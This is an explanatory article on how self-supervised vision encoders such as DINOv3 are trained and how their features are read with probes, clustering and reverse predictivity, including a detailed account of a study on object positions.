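# Interpreting what self-supervised image models learn

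## How self-supervised image models are trained and how their features are read

A self-supervised image model is a neural network that learns from pictures without human labels. Its encoder, the part people keep after training, turns an image or a piece of one into a fixed-length list of numbers called a feature vector, or embedding. Each vector is a point in a feature space, which has distances and directions but hundreds or thousands of dimensions. People now use these encoders as ready-made components. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, the World Resources Institute uses them to measure the height of tree canopies, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses them for Mars exploration robots.

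Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in a model's feature vectors will represent, so researchers interpret the model by working this out after training. They train small readout models on the vectors, study how the vectors are spaced and grouped, and compare that geometry with facts known from other sources. All of these methods depend on how training arranged the vectors.

### From an image to tokens

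Most current encoders are vision transformers, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced for image classification. The network cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into square patches $P$ pixels on a side. This gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of $D$ numbers ($D$ is 1,024 in the "Large" version). The network then adds to each vector a position embedding, a learned vector specific to the patch's place in the sequence. At the start of training, these embeddings hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours.

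The model adds one more learned vector, the class token, to the 196 patch vectors. This token does not correspond to any patch. All 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. The output is one patch token for each square and a class token that summarises the whole image. The class token is named for its role in supervised models, where a classifier takes it as input. Self-supervised models use the same name, although they are trained without labels.

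Attention mixes information across the image at every layer, so a patch token contains information about more than its own patch. For example, the token for a dog's ear can carry information about the sofa behind the dog.

### Four training objectives

The training objective, or loss, is the quantity that training minimises. Without labels, the training targets must come from the images themselves, and how they are derived determines which differences between images the encoder is trained to preserve. In a collection of photographs of beagles and whippets, some indoors and some outdoors, these could include differences in breed, setting or both.

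Contrastive learning trains the encoder to match pictures that come from the same original. In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each of the $N$ images in a batch yields two altered copies, or views, through random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. A small extra network, the projection head, maps each view's feature vector to another vector $z$. For a matching pair of views $i$ and $j$ the loss is

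$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1), $\tau$ is a positive constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over all $2N$ views in the batch except $i$ itself. The loss falls when $z_i$ moves towards its partner $z_j$ and away from the other $2N-2$ views. A low temperature exaggerates differences: similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 get weights in a ratio of about 1.5 to 1 at $\tau = 1$, and about 55 to 1 at $\tau = 0.1$. The general form of this loss goes by the name InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018).

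Training favours an encoder that keeps whatever two views of one photograph share and the rest of the batch lacks, and discards whatever the alterations change, such as exact colour and framing. The encoder can therefore keep the breed, but also the sofa, since two crops of an indoor photograph will often both contain some of it. Chen and colleagues point out that when cropping is the only alteration, the distribution of colours alone is enough to match the views, and that this is why adding colour distortion matters. Despite its name, the InfoNCE loss is not a reliable measure of how much information the features hold. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that the loss is not a valid estimator of mutual information. They found that a corrected version estimates it well but does not make the learned features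 any more useful.

Self-distillation trains a network without comparing different images. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which a student network and a teacher network each turn a view of an image into a probability distribution over a large set of arbitrary output categories. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher by minimising $-\sum P_t \log P_s$, where $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Only the student gets small crops, so training encourages it to keep whatever in a crop indicates the content of the larger view and to discard which crop it was. The two networks could match perfectly by giving every image the same output, but that output would be useless. To prevent this collapse, DINO subtracts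 a running mean from the teacher's outputs, so that no category dominates, and sharpens them with a low temperature, so that they do not become uniform.

Masked reconstruction hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder (MAE), which removes a random 75% of the patches, encodes the rest, and passes the result to a small decoder that predicts the missing pixel values. The loss is the mean squared error on the missing patches. It favours keeping any detail that helps predict those patches, including the colour and texture that a contrastive loss pushes out, and gives the encoder reason to drop only detail that doesn't help. It has no term that rewards similar vectors for different images.

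Explicit clustering puts groups into the objective itself. SwAV, from Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, learns a set of prototype vectors along with the encoder. It assigns each view to prototypes by similarity and trains the network to predict one view's assignment from the other view of the same image. The encoder should keep whatever determines the assignment, and gains little from differences among images that share one. To avoid collapse, SwAV requires each batch to spread equally over the prototypes. That rule holds whatever the batch contains: if nine photographs in ten showed beagles, the beagles would still have to fill nine tenths of the assignments between them. (Several of the other objectives also act like a clustering method, though nothing in their description mentions groups.)

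Current models combine these techniques. DINOv3, trained at Meta (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025, *DINOv3*), combines DINO's loss on the whole image with iBOT's loss, which trains the student to predict the teacher's output for masked patches. It uses SwAV's balancing procedure for both losses and adds a small term that pushes the vectors in a batch to spread out evenly. This mixture makes the model hard to assign to a single family. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) classifies DINOv3 as masked image modelling, while most accounts call it self-distillation.

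DINOv3's best-known addition is Gram anchoring. In long training runs, the class token kept improving while the patch tokens lost their link to their own locations, and segmentation scores fell after about 200,000 steps. Gram anchoring adds a loss that pulls the matrix of dot products between all pairs of patch tokens in an image towards the same matrix from an earlier stage of training. This loss therefore directly affects which patches resemble one another in DINOv3, which matters to anyone studying those similarities.

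### Four ways to read the features

All the usual readouts start from frozen features, which are vectors from an encoder whose weights no longer change. To see how the readouts differ, suppose an encoder outputs two numbers for each dog photograph. The first is +5 if the photograph was taken outdoors and −5 if it was taken indoors. The second is +1 for a beagle and −1 for a whippet. The four combinations are equally common.

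A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on frozen features to predict a known property. It learns one weight for each number in the feature vector and adds up the weighted values. For breed, the weights 0 and 1 give perfect accuracy, because a probe can ignore directions that don't improve its prediction. A probe's score needs a baseline, such as the score of the same probe on the untrained network. The score also depends on how the features encode the information. When He and colleagues shrank MAE's decoder from eight blocks to one, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, fell from 73.5% to 65.5%. Accuracy after fine-tuning, which can change the encoder's own weights, barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. He and colleagues attributed the drop in probe accuracy to the encoder's last layers specialising in reconstruction.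 The choice of layer matters for the same reason, but according to *PoseBench* (2026), most researchers choose it by convention or justify it with a brief test.

A nearest-neighbour readout trains nothing. It stores feature vectors with known labels, finds the $k$ of them closest to a new image, and lets them vote. Every direction counts according to its size, so a property has to shape the distances before this method can pick it up. Suppose the stored beagles were all indoors and the stored whippets all outdoors. A new outdoor beagle, at (5, 1), would lie 2 units from the whippets and 10 from its own breed, and the vote would go wrong. (A linear probe trained on so lopsided a collection would probably fail as well, since setting separates its examples more widely than breed does.)

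Comparing linear-probe and nearest-neighbour accuracy on the same encoder shows how far a property dominates the feature space. In the DINO paper, Caron and colleagues report that SimCLR features reach 69.1% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 60.7% with nearest neighbours, while DINO features from a small vision transformer reach 77.0% and 74.5%. SimCLR's features therefore contain a good deal of category information that a probe can extract but that distances mostly don't reflect. The two encoders also differ in architecture, but MoCo v2, another contrastive method, still has a larger gap than DINO on the same transformer, at 72.7% and 64.4%.

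k-means clustering uses no labels at all. The analyst picks a number $k$; the algorithm places $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It seeks the grouping with the smallest total squared distance from points to centres. With $k = 2$, splitting the dogs by setting leaves an average squared distance of 1, and splitting them by breed leaves 25, so the indoor and outdoor groups win easily. With $k = 4$ all four combinations appear. With $k = 3$ the algorithm would still return three groups.

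Principal components are the directions along which the vectors vary most, in descending order of variance, each at right angles to those before it. In the dog example, the first component is setting, which accounts for 25/26 of the variance (96%), and the second is breed, which accounts for the remaining 4%. Researchers often colour patch tokens by their first three components, one each for red, green and blue, so that a dog and its background appear in different colours. The signs of the components and their pairing with colours are arbitrary. Siméoni and colleagues tried all 48 combinations for each picture and printed the "visually most compelling one". This selection does not change the geometry, but it is a reason to treat the pictures as illustrations.

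### Where the models stand

DINOv3 remains the usual reference point among self-supervised encoders. Its largest version has 6.7 billion parameters, and its main training set contains 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. A linear probe on its class token reaches 88.4% on ImageNet, compared with 87.3% for its predecessor DINOv2 and 89.3% for the best of the compared models that learned from images paired with text. DINOv3 leads when the probe uses patch tokens instead. In a linear segmentation test on the ADE20k dataset, which scores the overlap between predicted and true regions, it gets 55.9, compared with 49.5 for DINOv2 and 42.7 for the better of two image-and-text models. Later work builds on DINOv3 or compares against it. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) credits it with advancing self-supervised learning, and *UltraBench 2* (2026), a test suite for ultrasound images, includes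 it as a strong general-purpose baseline.

Recent work has returned to pixel reconstruction. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, enlarged MAE, hid bigger blocks of the image and trained on two billion web images. With a linear readout of depth in indoor scenes, their model has an error of 0.366, compared with 0.559 for a somewhat larger DINOv3 model, though it does slightly worse on driving scenes in another depth test. Combining the two approaches may also help. In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026), adding masked pixel reconstruction to DINOv2's losses modestly improved five of six measures.

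### Four claims that run together

When researchers see a good probe score or a clean-looking cluster, they often write something like "the model has learned dog breeds". That claim can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

It may mean that breed is decodable, that is, that a specified kind of probe can predict breed from the feature vector. In the two-number example, such a probe can do this with perfect accuracy.

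A property can be perfectly decodable from a model's feature vectors and still be a minor part of what they encode. A probe predicts the property from the vector, while reverse predictivity measures the share of the vector's variance that the property explains. For breed, that share is 4%. A vector of 4,096 numbers, the size of DINOv3's, has room for a great many such properties.

If a probe can decode breed from a vector, the model may use breed, so that altering this part of the vector would change what later stages compute. The probe cannot establish this, because the researcher supplied its weights and the network may contain nothing like them. Chen and colleagues added random rotation to SimCLR's image alterations, then trained small networks as probes to classify which of four rotations an image had undergone. The probes were right 67.6% of the time from the encoder's output, but only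 25.6% of the time from the output of the projection head, which feeds the loss. Guessing would give 25%. The matching scored by the loss could therefore hardly have depended on rotation, even though rotation was easy to decode from the encoder's output, which is what researchers usually download and study.

Finally, the sentence may mean that the groups in the feature space exist in the world, so that beagles and whippets would be two kinds of dog even if nobody had trained a network. No calculation on the feature vectors alone can settle this. The k-means algorithm returns as many groups as the analyst requests, and in the example its best two groups are photographs taken in rooms and photographs taken in gardens. Someone who saw only the clusters, and knew only that the photographs showed dogs, might mistake these groups for two breeds.

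An encoder that separates beagles from whippets without ever receiving a label can seem to have discovered the categories itself, whereas a supervised classifier learns them from labels that people supplied. Some results do look like discoveries. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) recounts one from DINO, which was never shown object outlines in training. The regions that DINO's class token attends to score 45.9 for overlap with hand-drawn object masks, compared with 27.3 for a supervised transformer.

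Self-supervised training uses no labels, but people still influence what the model learns. They choose which alterations to an image the encoder must ignore, and Yang and colleagues argue that these choices take over the role of the ground truth. Yang and colleagues advocate a rival objective, but their own method also filters its images by how hard they are to reconstruct and how varied their colours are. People also choose the training images. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion images, ran k-means on the images' DINOv2 features, and sampled evenly across the resulting clusters. They added images that resembled those in selected datasets, and drew a tenth of the training batches from ImageNet alone. In shorter trial runs, accuracy at identifying plant and animal species was 70.1% after training on the raw pool and 87.0% after training on the curated mixture.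 Clusters in DINOv2's feature space thus helped determine which images DINOv3 was trained on, and that selection may explain some of the groups in DINOv3's own feature space.

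## What an accurate linear probe shows about object positions in DINOv3

Object positions are convenient for testing probes because a program that draws a picture can record exactly where it places each object. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated 20,000 cartoon scenes this way and trained a linear probe to predict the positions of the people and animals from DINOv3's class token. The probe reached an R² of 0.88. R² is the share of the variance that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that such a score is weak evidence that position is one of the main axes of the model's feature space, although many researchers would take it as support for that claim. Their argument extends a ten-year-old dispute about probes, which took place mostly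 in research on language models.

### How probes came to need controls

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed training a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each layer of an image classifier without affecting the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error on ImageNet fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block measured.

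No layer can add information about the category, since each works only from the previous layer's output. But the category becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but someone near the lion would find only the photograph useful.

The same paper warns that a probe with too many inputs can overfit. Large networks can fit even random labels on ImageNet, and a probe that did so would measure nothing. The paper also describes a small network for recognising handwritten digits, whose randomly weighted layers cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2% before any training. Good probe accuracy on a trained network therefore doesn't show that training is responsible for it.

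*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe's accuracy could come from its own memorisation. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have got most of its real-task score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn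 the task as well as on the model's representations.

Their control also revealed a difference between a trained and an untrained network that accuracy barely showed. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version with random weights, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the random one. Hewitt and Liang inferred that the probe on the random network relied more on recognising individual words.

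*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best possible model for one is a pure memoriser, and because the tasks don't resemble language, since "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. Belinkov (2021) reviewed the dispute in *Probing Classifiers* and noted that no choice of control labels can settle whether the model uses the probed property. In one experiment he describes, probes could predict a property even when it had been constant throughout the model's training data and so could not have helped the model with its task. He also describes proposals to report results for probes of increasing capacity instead of defending the choice of a single probe.

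Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to check whether a probe on a language model's reasoning detects anything beyond how far along the reasoning is. But the original version needs recurring items that a probe can memorise, such as the words in a vocabulary, and scenes in which every object's position varies continuously have no obvious equivalent. The random-initialisation baseline, which repeats the analysis on the same architecture before any training, does carry over to these scenes.

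### Positions in SVG-World

Kutluozen and colleagues' SVG-World is a collection of scenes that a program draws from lists of random numbers. Each list sets the horizontal position, depth, facing direction and skin hue of four people, and the horizontal position and depth of two animals. The program can draw any layout in two styles: AquaWorld, where the animals are a dolphin and a turtle, and WestWorld, where they are two horses. Each style has 10,000 pictures, half for training the probes and half for testing them. The main results concern the twelve numbers that give the six figures' horizontal positions and depths.

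The encoder is DINOv3-B/16, a mid-sized DINOv3 model that outputs 768-number vectors. The probe is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With a fixed penalty, the average R² was 0.88 for the trained encoder and 0.33 for the untrained one. Much of that gap came from the penalty. The untrained encoder's features have 14 to 29 times less variance, so a probe needs larger weights to use them, and a fixed penalty lowers its R² more. When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each encoder, the average R² rose to 0.91 for the trained encoder and 0.66 for the untrained one. Training helped most with the animals, which are small. With the fixed penalty, their R² was 0.87 for the trained encoder and 0.17 for the untrained one, compared with 0.89 and 0.41 for the people.

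A linear probe on the raw pixels, with each picture shrunk to 32 by 32, predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995. This even simpler baseline does better than either network. Position is easy to extract from these pictures without an encoder, so DINOv3's score shows that the encoder preserved most of this information, but not that it computed the positions.

The score also doesn't show that the encoder keeps track of which object is where. Every person and animal in SVG-World moves within its own fixed lane, so a probe for the dolphin's position only has to detect how far along that lane something appears. In an earlier set of pictures, Kutluozen and colleagues put two cartoon faces anywhere on the canvas and trained probes to predict the features of the left face and the right face. No property of either face reached an R² much above 0.45. (This is a harsh test, because which face counts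 as the left one depends on both positions, and a linear probe has no good way to apply such a rule.)

### Why random features can be enough

The untrained network's 0.66 may seem high for a network that has learned nothing, but there is a general reason to expect it. Write $\psi_\omega(x)$ for a feature of image $x$ that a network computes with random weights $\omega$. Suppose that some property $y$, such as the turtle's depth, equals a weighted average over all the features that could have been drawn:

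$$y(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right]$$

Here $\beta(\omega)$ is the weight on each possible feature. A network with $d$ random features contains a sample of them. If a probe gives the $i$-th feature the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$, its prediction is the average over that sample:

$$\hat y(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

A sample average approaches the true average as the sample grows. If no feature exceeds $K$ in size and the mean square of the weights is at most $B^2$, the expected squared error is at most $K^2B^2/d$. Doubling the number of features halves this bound. A property that changes smoothly from image to image needs only modest weights, while an erratic one needs a large $B$ and therefore many more features. For $k$ properties together, the total error is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

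$$d \ge \frac{kK^2B^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

This derivation does not require the features to be related to $y$. A linear probe can decode almost any smooth property from enough random features.

The theorem shows that good probe weights exist, but a probe still has to learn them from a finite set of images, and 768 features may not be enough for a particular property. They evidently were not enough for the animals in SVG-World. Wider networks can do better. A probe on an untrained ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, reached an R² of 0.95 on the positions, slightly above the 0.93 for the trained version.

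Kutluozen and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of encoder that both give good probe scores. They define a linear world model as an encoder $f$ for which

$$f(x) = W\tilde y(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $\tilde y$ contains the chosen factors (here the twelve positions), rescaled to be uncorrelated and to have variance 1. $W$ is a fixed matrix, $\mu$ is a constant vector, and $\varepsilon$ is a remainder that is uncorrelated with the factors. The variance of $\varepsilon$ must be at most $\sigma^2$ times the variance of $W\tilde y$, with a small $\sigma^2$. In such an encoder, knowing where the six figures stand would let someone reconstruct most of the feature vector with a linear formula. The alternative, which they call a kernel machine, is a large and mostly curved expansion of the input in which the positions happen to be linearly readable and account for little of the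 variation.

### Predicting the features from the positions

The most direct way to distinguish the two is to run the regression backwards and measure reverse predictivity. If $\hat f(y)$ is the best linear prediction of the feature vector from the factors, then

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-\hat f(y(x))\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-\mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

The idea comes from neuroscience. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) found that recordings from monkeys' brains predict the units of image models less well than the models predict the recordings. Recordings from one monkey, however, predicted another's equally well in both directions. The study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2026, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

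In a more lopsided version of the dog example, an encoder outputs two independent features with variances 100 and 1, and the property of interest is exactly the second feature. A probe predicts the property perfectly, so R² is 1. But the property explains only 1/101 of the total variance, so reverse predictivity is about 0.01.

For DINOv3-B/16's class token on SVG-World, reverse predictivity was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the untrained network. Training thus multiplied the share of the token's variance that the positions linearly explain by about nine, but multiplied the tuned probe's R² by only 1.4. If the token consisted of 768 independent features of equal variance and twelve of them were the positions, reverse predictivity would be 12/768, or about 0.016. In the trained encoder, the positions explain far more of the variance than that, but about four fifths of it still has no linear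 relation to them.

How low is 0.18? Twelve factors cannot explain everything in a vector that varies in more than twelve independent directions, even in the best case. Linear predictions from $r$ independent factors always lie within a flat $r$-dimensional slice of feature space, and no such slice contains more variance than the one along the first $r$ principal components. This gives a ceiling:

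$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_r}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th component. In the two-feature example the ceiling for one property is 100/101, so the property reaches only 0.01 of what it could. On AquaWorld, DINOv3's class token had a reverse predictivity of 0.212 and a ceiling of 0.609. The positions therefore reached 0.35 of their ceiling, compared with 0.05 for the untrained network. Averaged over both styles the figures were 0.31 and 0.04. The shrunken raw pixels reached 0.42, more than DINOv3 did. Training made position far more prominent than it is in a random network, but by this measure no more prominent than it already was in the picture.

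From the small to the large DINOv3 model, the probe's R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169 and the positions' share of the ceiling fell from 0.38 to 0.26. A larger encoder apparently keeps positions more accurately but also keeps more information about everything else. Ranking these models by probe score therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by how much of the feature space is about position.

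### Leading directions and a change of style

Spectral concentration ignores how much variance the directions have and asks whether the main ones line up with the factors. Take the first $r$ principal components, where $r$ is again the number of independent factors, and rescale each to variance 1 so that they count equally. The score is the average share of each component that the factors explain:

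$$SC = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} R^2_i$$

Here $R^2_i$ is the share of the $i$-th component's variance explained by a linear prediction from the factors. In the two-feature example, the only component to consider is the first feature, which is unrelated to the property, so the score is 0. Including both components would raise the score to 0.5, but for a perfect linear world model, adding components beyond $r$ lowers the score. At $r = 12$, averaged over the two styles, DINOv3-B/16 scored 0.26 and its untrained counterpart 0.03. On AquaWorld, 90% of the variance that the positions could explain was in the first 17 components of the trained encoder, compared with the first 55 to 59 for the untrained networks.

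Kutluozen and colleagues also tested whether a probe still works after a change of drawing style. They trained probes on the average of the patch tokens in one style and applied them to the other, after centring the features of each style on their own mean. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network. The gap between the two networks was about 0.4 in both conditions, which they consider the strongest sign that DINOv3 encodes position itself rather than a pattern specific to each style. Positions of animals transferred particularly well, with a correlation of about 0.76, even though one style showed horses where the other showed a dolphin and a turtle.

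Correlation is a lenient measure here because it ignores errors of scale. When the class-token probes had to predict actual positions in the new style, R² was −58.8, far worse than guessing the average. After Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the output using half of the pictures in the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the untrained network. So the trained network's directions carry over in part, but a probe fitted to one style would predict positions poorly in the other. Some encoders also did little or no better on this test after training. The cross-style correlation for CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, was 0.34 after training and 0.31 before it. An untrained ResNet-50 did better than the trained one.

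Kutluozen and colleagues used a simulation to check whether these tests detect a linear world model when there is one. A small network received two hidden numbers in scrambled form, as 256 cosine waves. Some copies kept their random weights, and others were trained to output the two numbers. With 1,024 features, a probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly from every version. Reverse predictivity, the test that the simulation supports best, was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for the ordinary trained one and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Reading a number from a low-variance direction requires large weights, so with this penalty training has a reason to put the two numbers in the main directions. Spectral concentration separated the networks less well. At the same width, the random network scored 0.71, which is too close to the trained networks'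 near-perfect scores for the test to be of much use alone.

Kutluozen and colleagues doubt that self-supervised encoders are linear world models, since nothing in the training favours the factors a researcher picks later. But Klindt and LeCun (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that one self-supervised method, LeJEPA, can recover the hidden variables behind its data up to a linear map. LeJEPA trains related views to have similar vectors and the vectors as a whole to follow a Gaussian distribution. The proof assumes that the hidden variables change over time by a steady process with added noise, and within that class of worlds the guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. The theorem doesn't conflict with the DINOv3 measurements, because DINOv3 has a different objective and SVG-World draws its positions uniformly. It does suggest that whether an encoder is a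 linear world model depends on the objective and the data, and that Kutluozen and colleagues' doubt shouldn't extend to self-supervised learning in general.

### How the answer changes with the pictures and the factors

Kutluozen and colleagues repeated the measurements on other images. dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D are standard datasets in which each picture shows a single object with known properties, such as position, size or colour. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Each cell below gives the result for trained DINOv3-B/16 and then for the untrained network, both using the class token.

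| Images | Probe R² | Reverse predictivity | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World, both styles | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |

The results on the photographs are similar to those on SVG-World. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the untrained network has a far higher reverse predictivity than the trained one. On MPI3D, which network scores higher depends on whether one divides the scores by the ceiling.

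The reason seems to be that when a single object appears against a plain background, its properties account for much of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes the reverse predictivity of raw pixels is 0.84, compared with 0.17 on SVG-World. If an untrained encoder's output stays close to its input, the object's properties also account for much of the variation in that output. On dSprites a few directions held most of the untrained DINOv3's variance, and most of that variance was linear in the factors. A network can therefore score well on reverse predictivity without having learned anything. This is why Kutluozen and colleagues treat passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen factors.

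The choice of factors matters just as much, including how the analyst writes them as numbers. On 3D Shapes, the untrained network leads by 0.56 when cyclic factors such as hue enter as the sine and cosine of an angle, but the trained network leads by 0.08 when they enter as positions in a list. This change reversed which network led in two of the six combinations of encoder and dataset that Kutluozen and colleagues tried (DINOv3 and CLIP on the three datasets).

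A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an encoder outputs only $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where $\theta$ is an angle spread evenly from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, so the vector contains nothing but the angle. Reverse predictivity is 1 if the analyst supplies sine and cosine as the factors, but it drops to $3/\pi^2$, about 0.30, if the analyst supplies $\theta$ itself, because a straight line in $\theta$ explains none of the cosine and only part of the sine. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found similar codes in language models, which arrange the days of the week in a circle and some numbers along a spiral. A low score for a factor can therefore mean that the encoder represents it faithfully along a curve.

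Ordinary probes have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues describe a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead used probes to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. The vectors already contained the information, but the first probes used the wrong description of it.

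Variance is also an imperfect guide to importance. In the two-feature example, a later layer could multiply the second feature by ten and give it as much influence as the first. Reverse predictivity would stay at 0.01, because it measures how much of the vector's variance a property accounts for, not how the rest of the network uses it. Object positions in DINOv3 are easy to decode, and training made them more prominent than chance would, but they are a minority of what the vector encodes. Finding out whether DINOv3 uses them would require an experiment on the model itself.

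### When a linear representation defeats a probe

A probe can also fail when a representation is perfectly linear. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two ideas that researchers often treat as one. Factors are linearly represented if the feature vector is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the value of its factor: $f = \sum_j y_j a_j$. They are linearly accessible if a linear probe can recover each value. A probe with weights $b_i$ returns

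$$\hat y_i = \sum_j y_j\,\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$$

so every other factor that is present adds an error unless its direction is at right angles to the probe. With more factors than dimensions, a situation known as superposition, there aren't enough right angles to go round.

A linear probe can fail on a new combination of factors even when there are only three factors in two dimensions. Let their directions be $a_1 = (1, 0)$, $a_2 = (0, 1)$ and $a_3 = (-0.8, -0.6)$, let their values lie between 0 and 1, and let no more than two be present at once. Suppose a probe is trained to detect whether factor 1 exceeds 0.5. If the training images contain only factors 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, checking whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 always gives the right answer. But a new image with factor 1 at 0.9 and factor 3 at 0.7 has the vector $(0.34, -0.42)$, so the probe wrongly classifies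 factor 1 as low. Both values can still be recovered from the vector, because only a mixture of factors 1 and 3 can point in that direction, and solving for the two amounts gives 0.9 and 0.7 exactly. This requires working out which factors are present before solving for them, which is not a linear operation.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this kind of failure, in which a probe does well on familiar combinations and badly on new ones. In simulations with up to 500 factors, linear probes were right 83% of the time on new combinations. A method that first learned the directions and then solved for the factors in each input was right 92% of the time. (Sparse autoencoders are a faster attempt at the same thing, and in these simulations they had no consistent advantage over the probes.)

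Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million possible factors and 100 present at once, recovering the factors takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. The largest DINOv3 model has 4,096. Both estimates come from formulas that describe how the requirement grows, with the unknown constants set to 1, so the contrast is more reliable than the figures. The linear requirement, which comes from Garg and colleagues, also covers the worst combination of factors. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for typical combinations, the number of dimensions needs to grow only in proportion to the number of factors present, rather than roughly with its square. This makes the problem less severe, but with the same million factors, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's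 formula still gives about 15,000 dimensions as enough to guarantee recovery, though fewer may be enough in practice.

It is unclear how often this affects probes on real encoders. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested two language models, but only on familiar combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text. On the larger model, linear probes scored 95.6% and the better method scored 95.8%. Kutluozen and colleagues did withhold combinations when they tested probes on DINOv3. They trained the probes on half of the joint values of two factors in dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D and tested them on the other half, and the scores hardly changed from those in the table. But those pictures vary in only a handful of ways, and the encoder has 768 dimensions to represent them, so the result is weak evidence about photographs in which hundreds of things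 could be present.

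## How DINOv2, iBOT and MAE store depth differently

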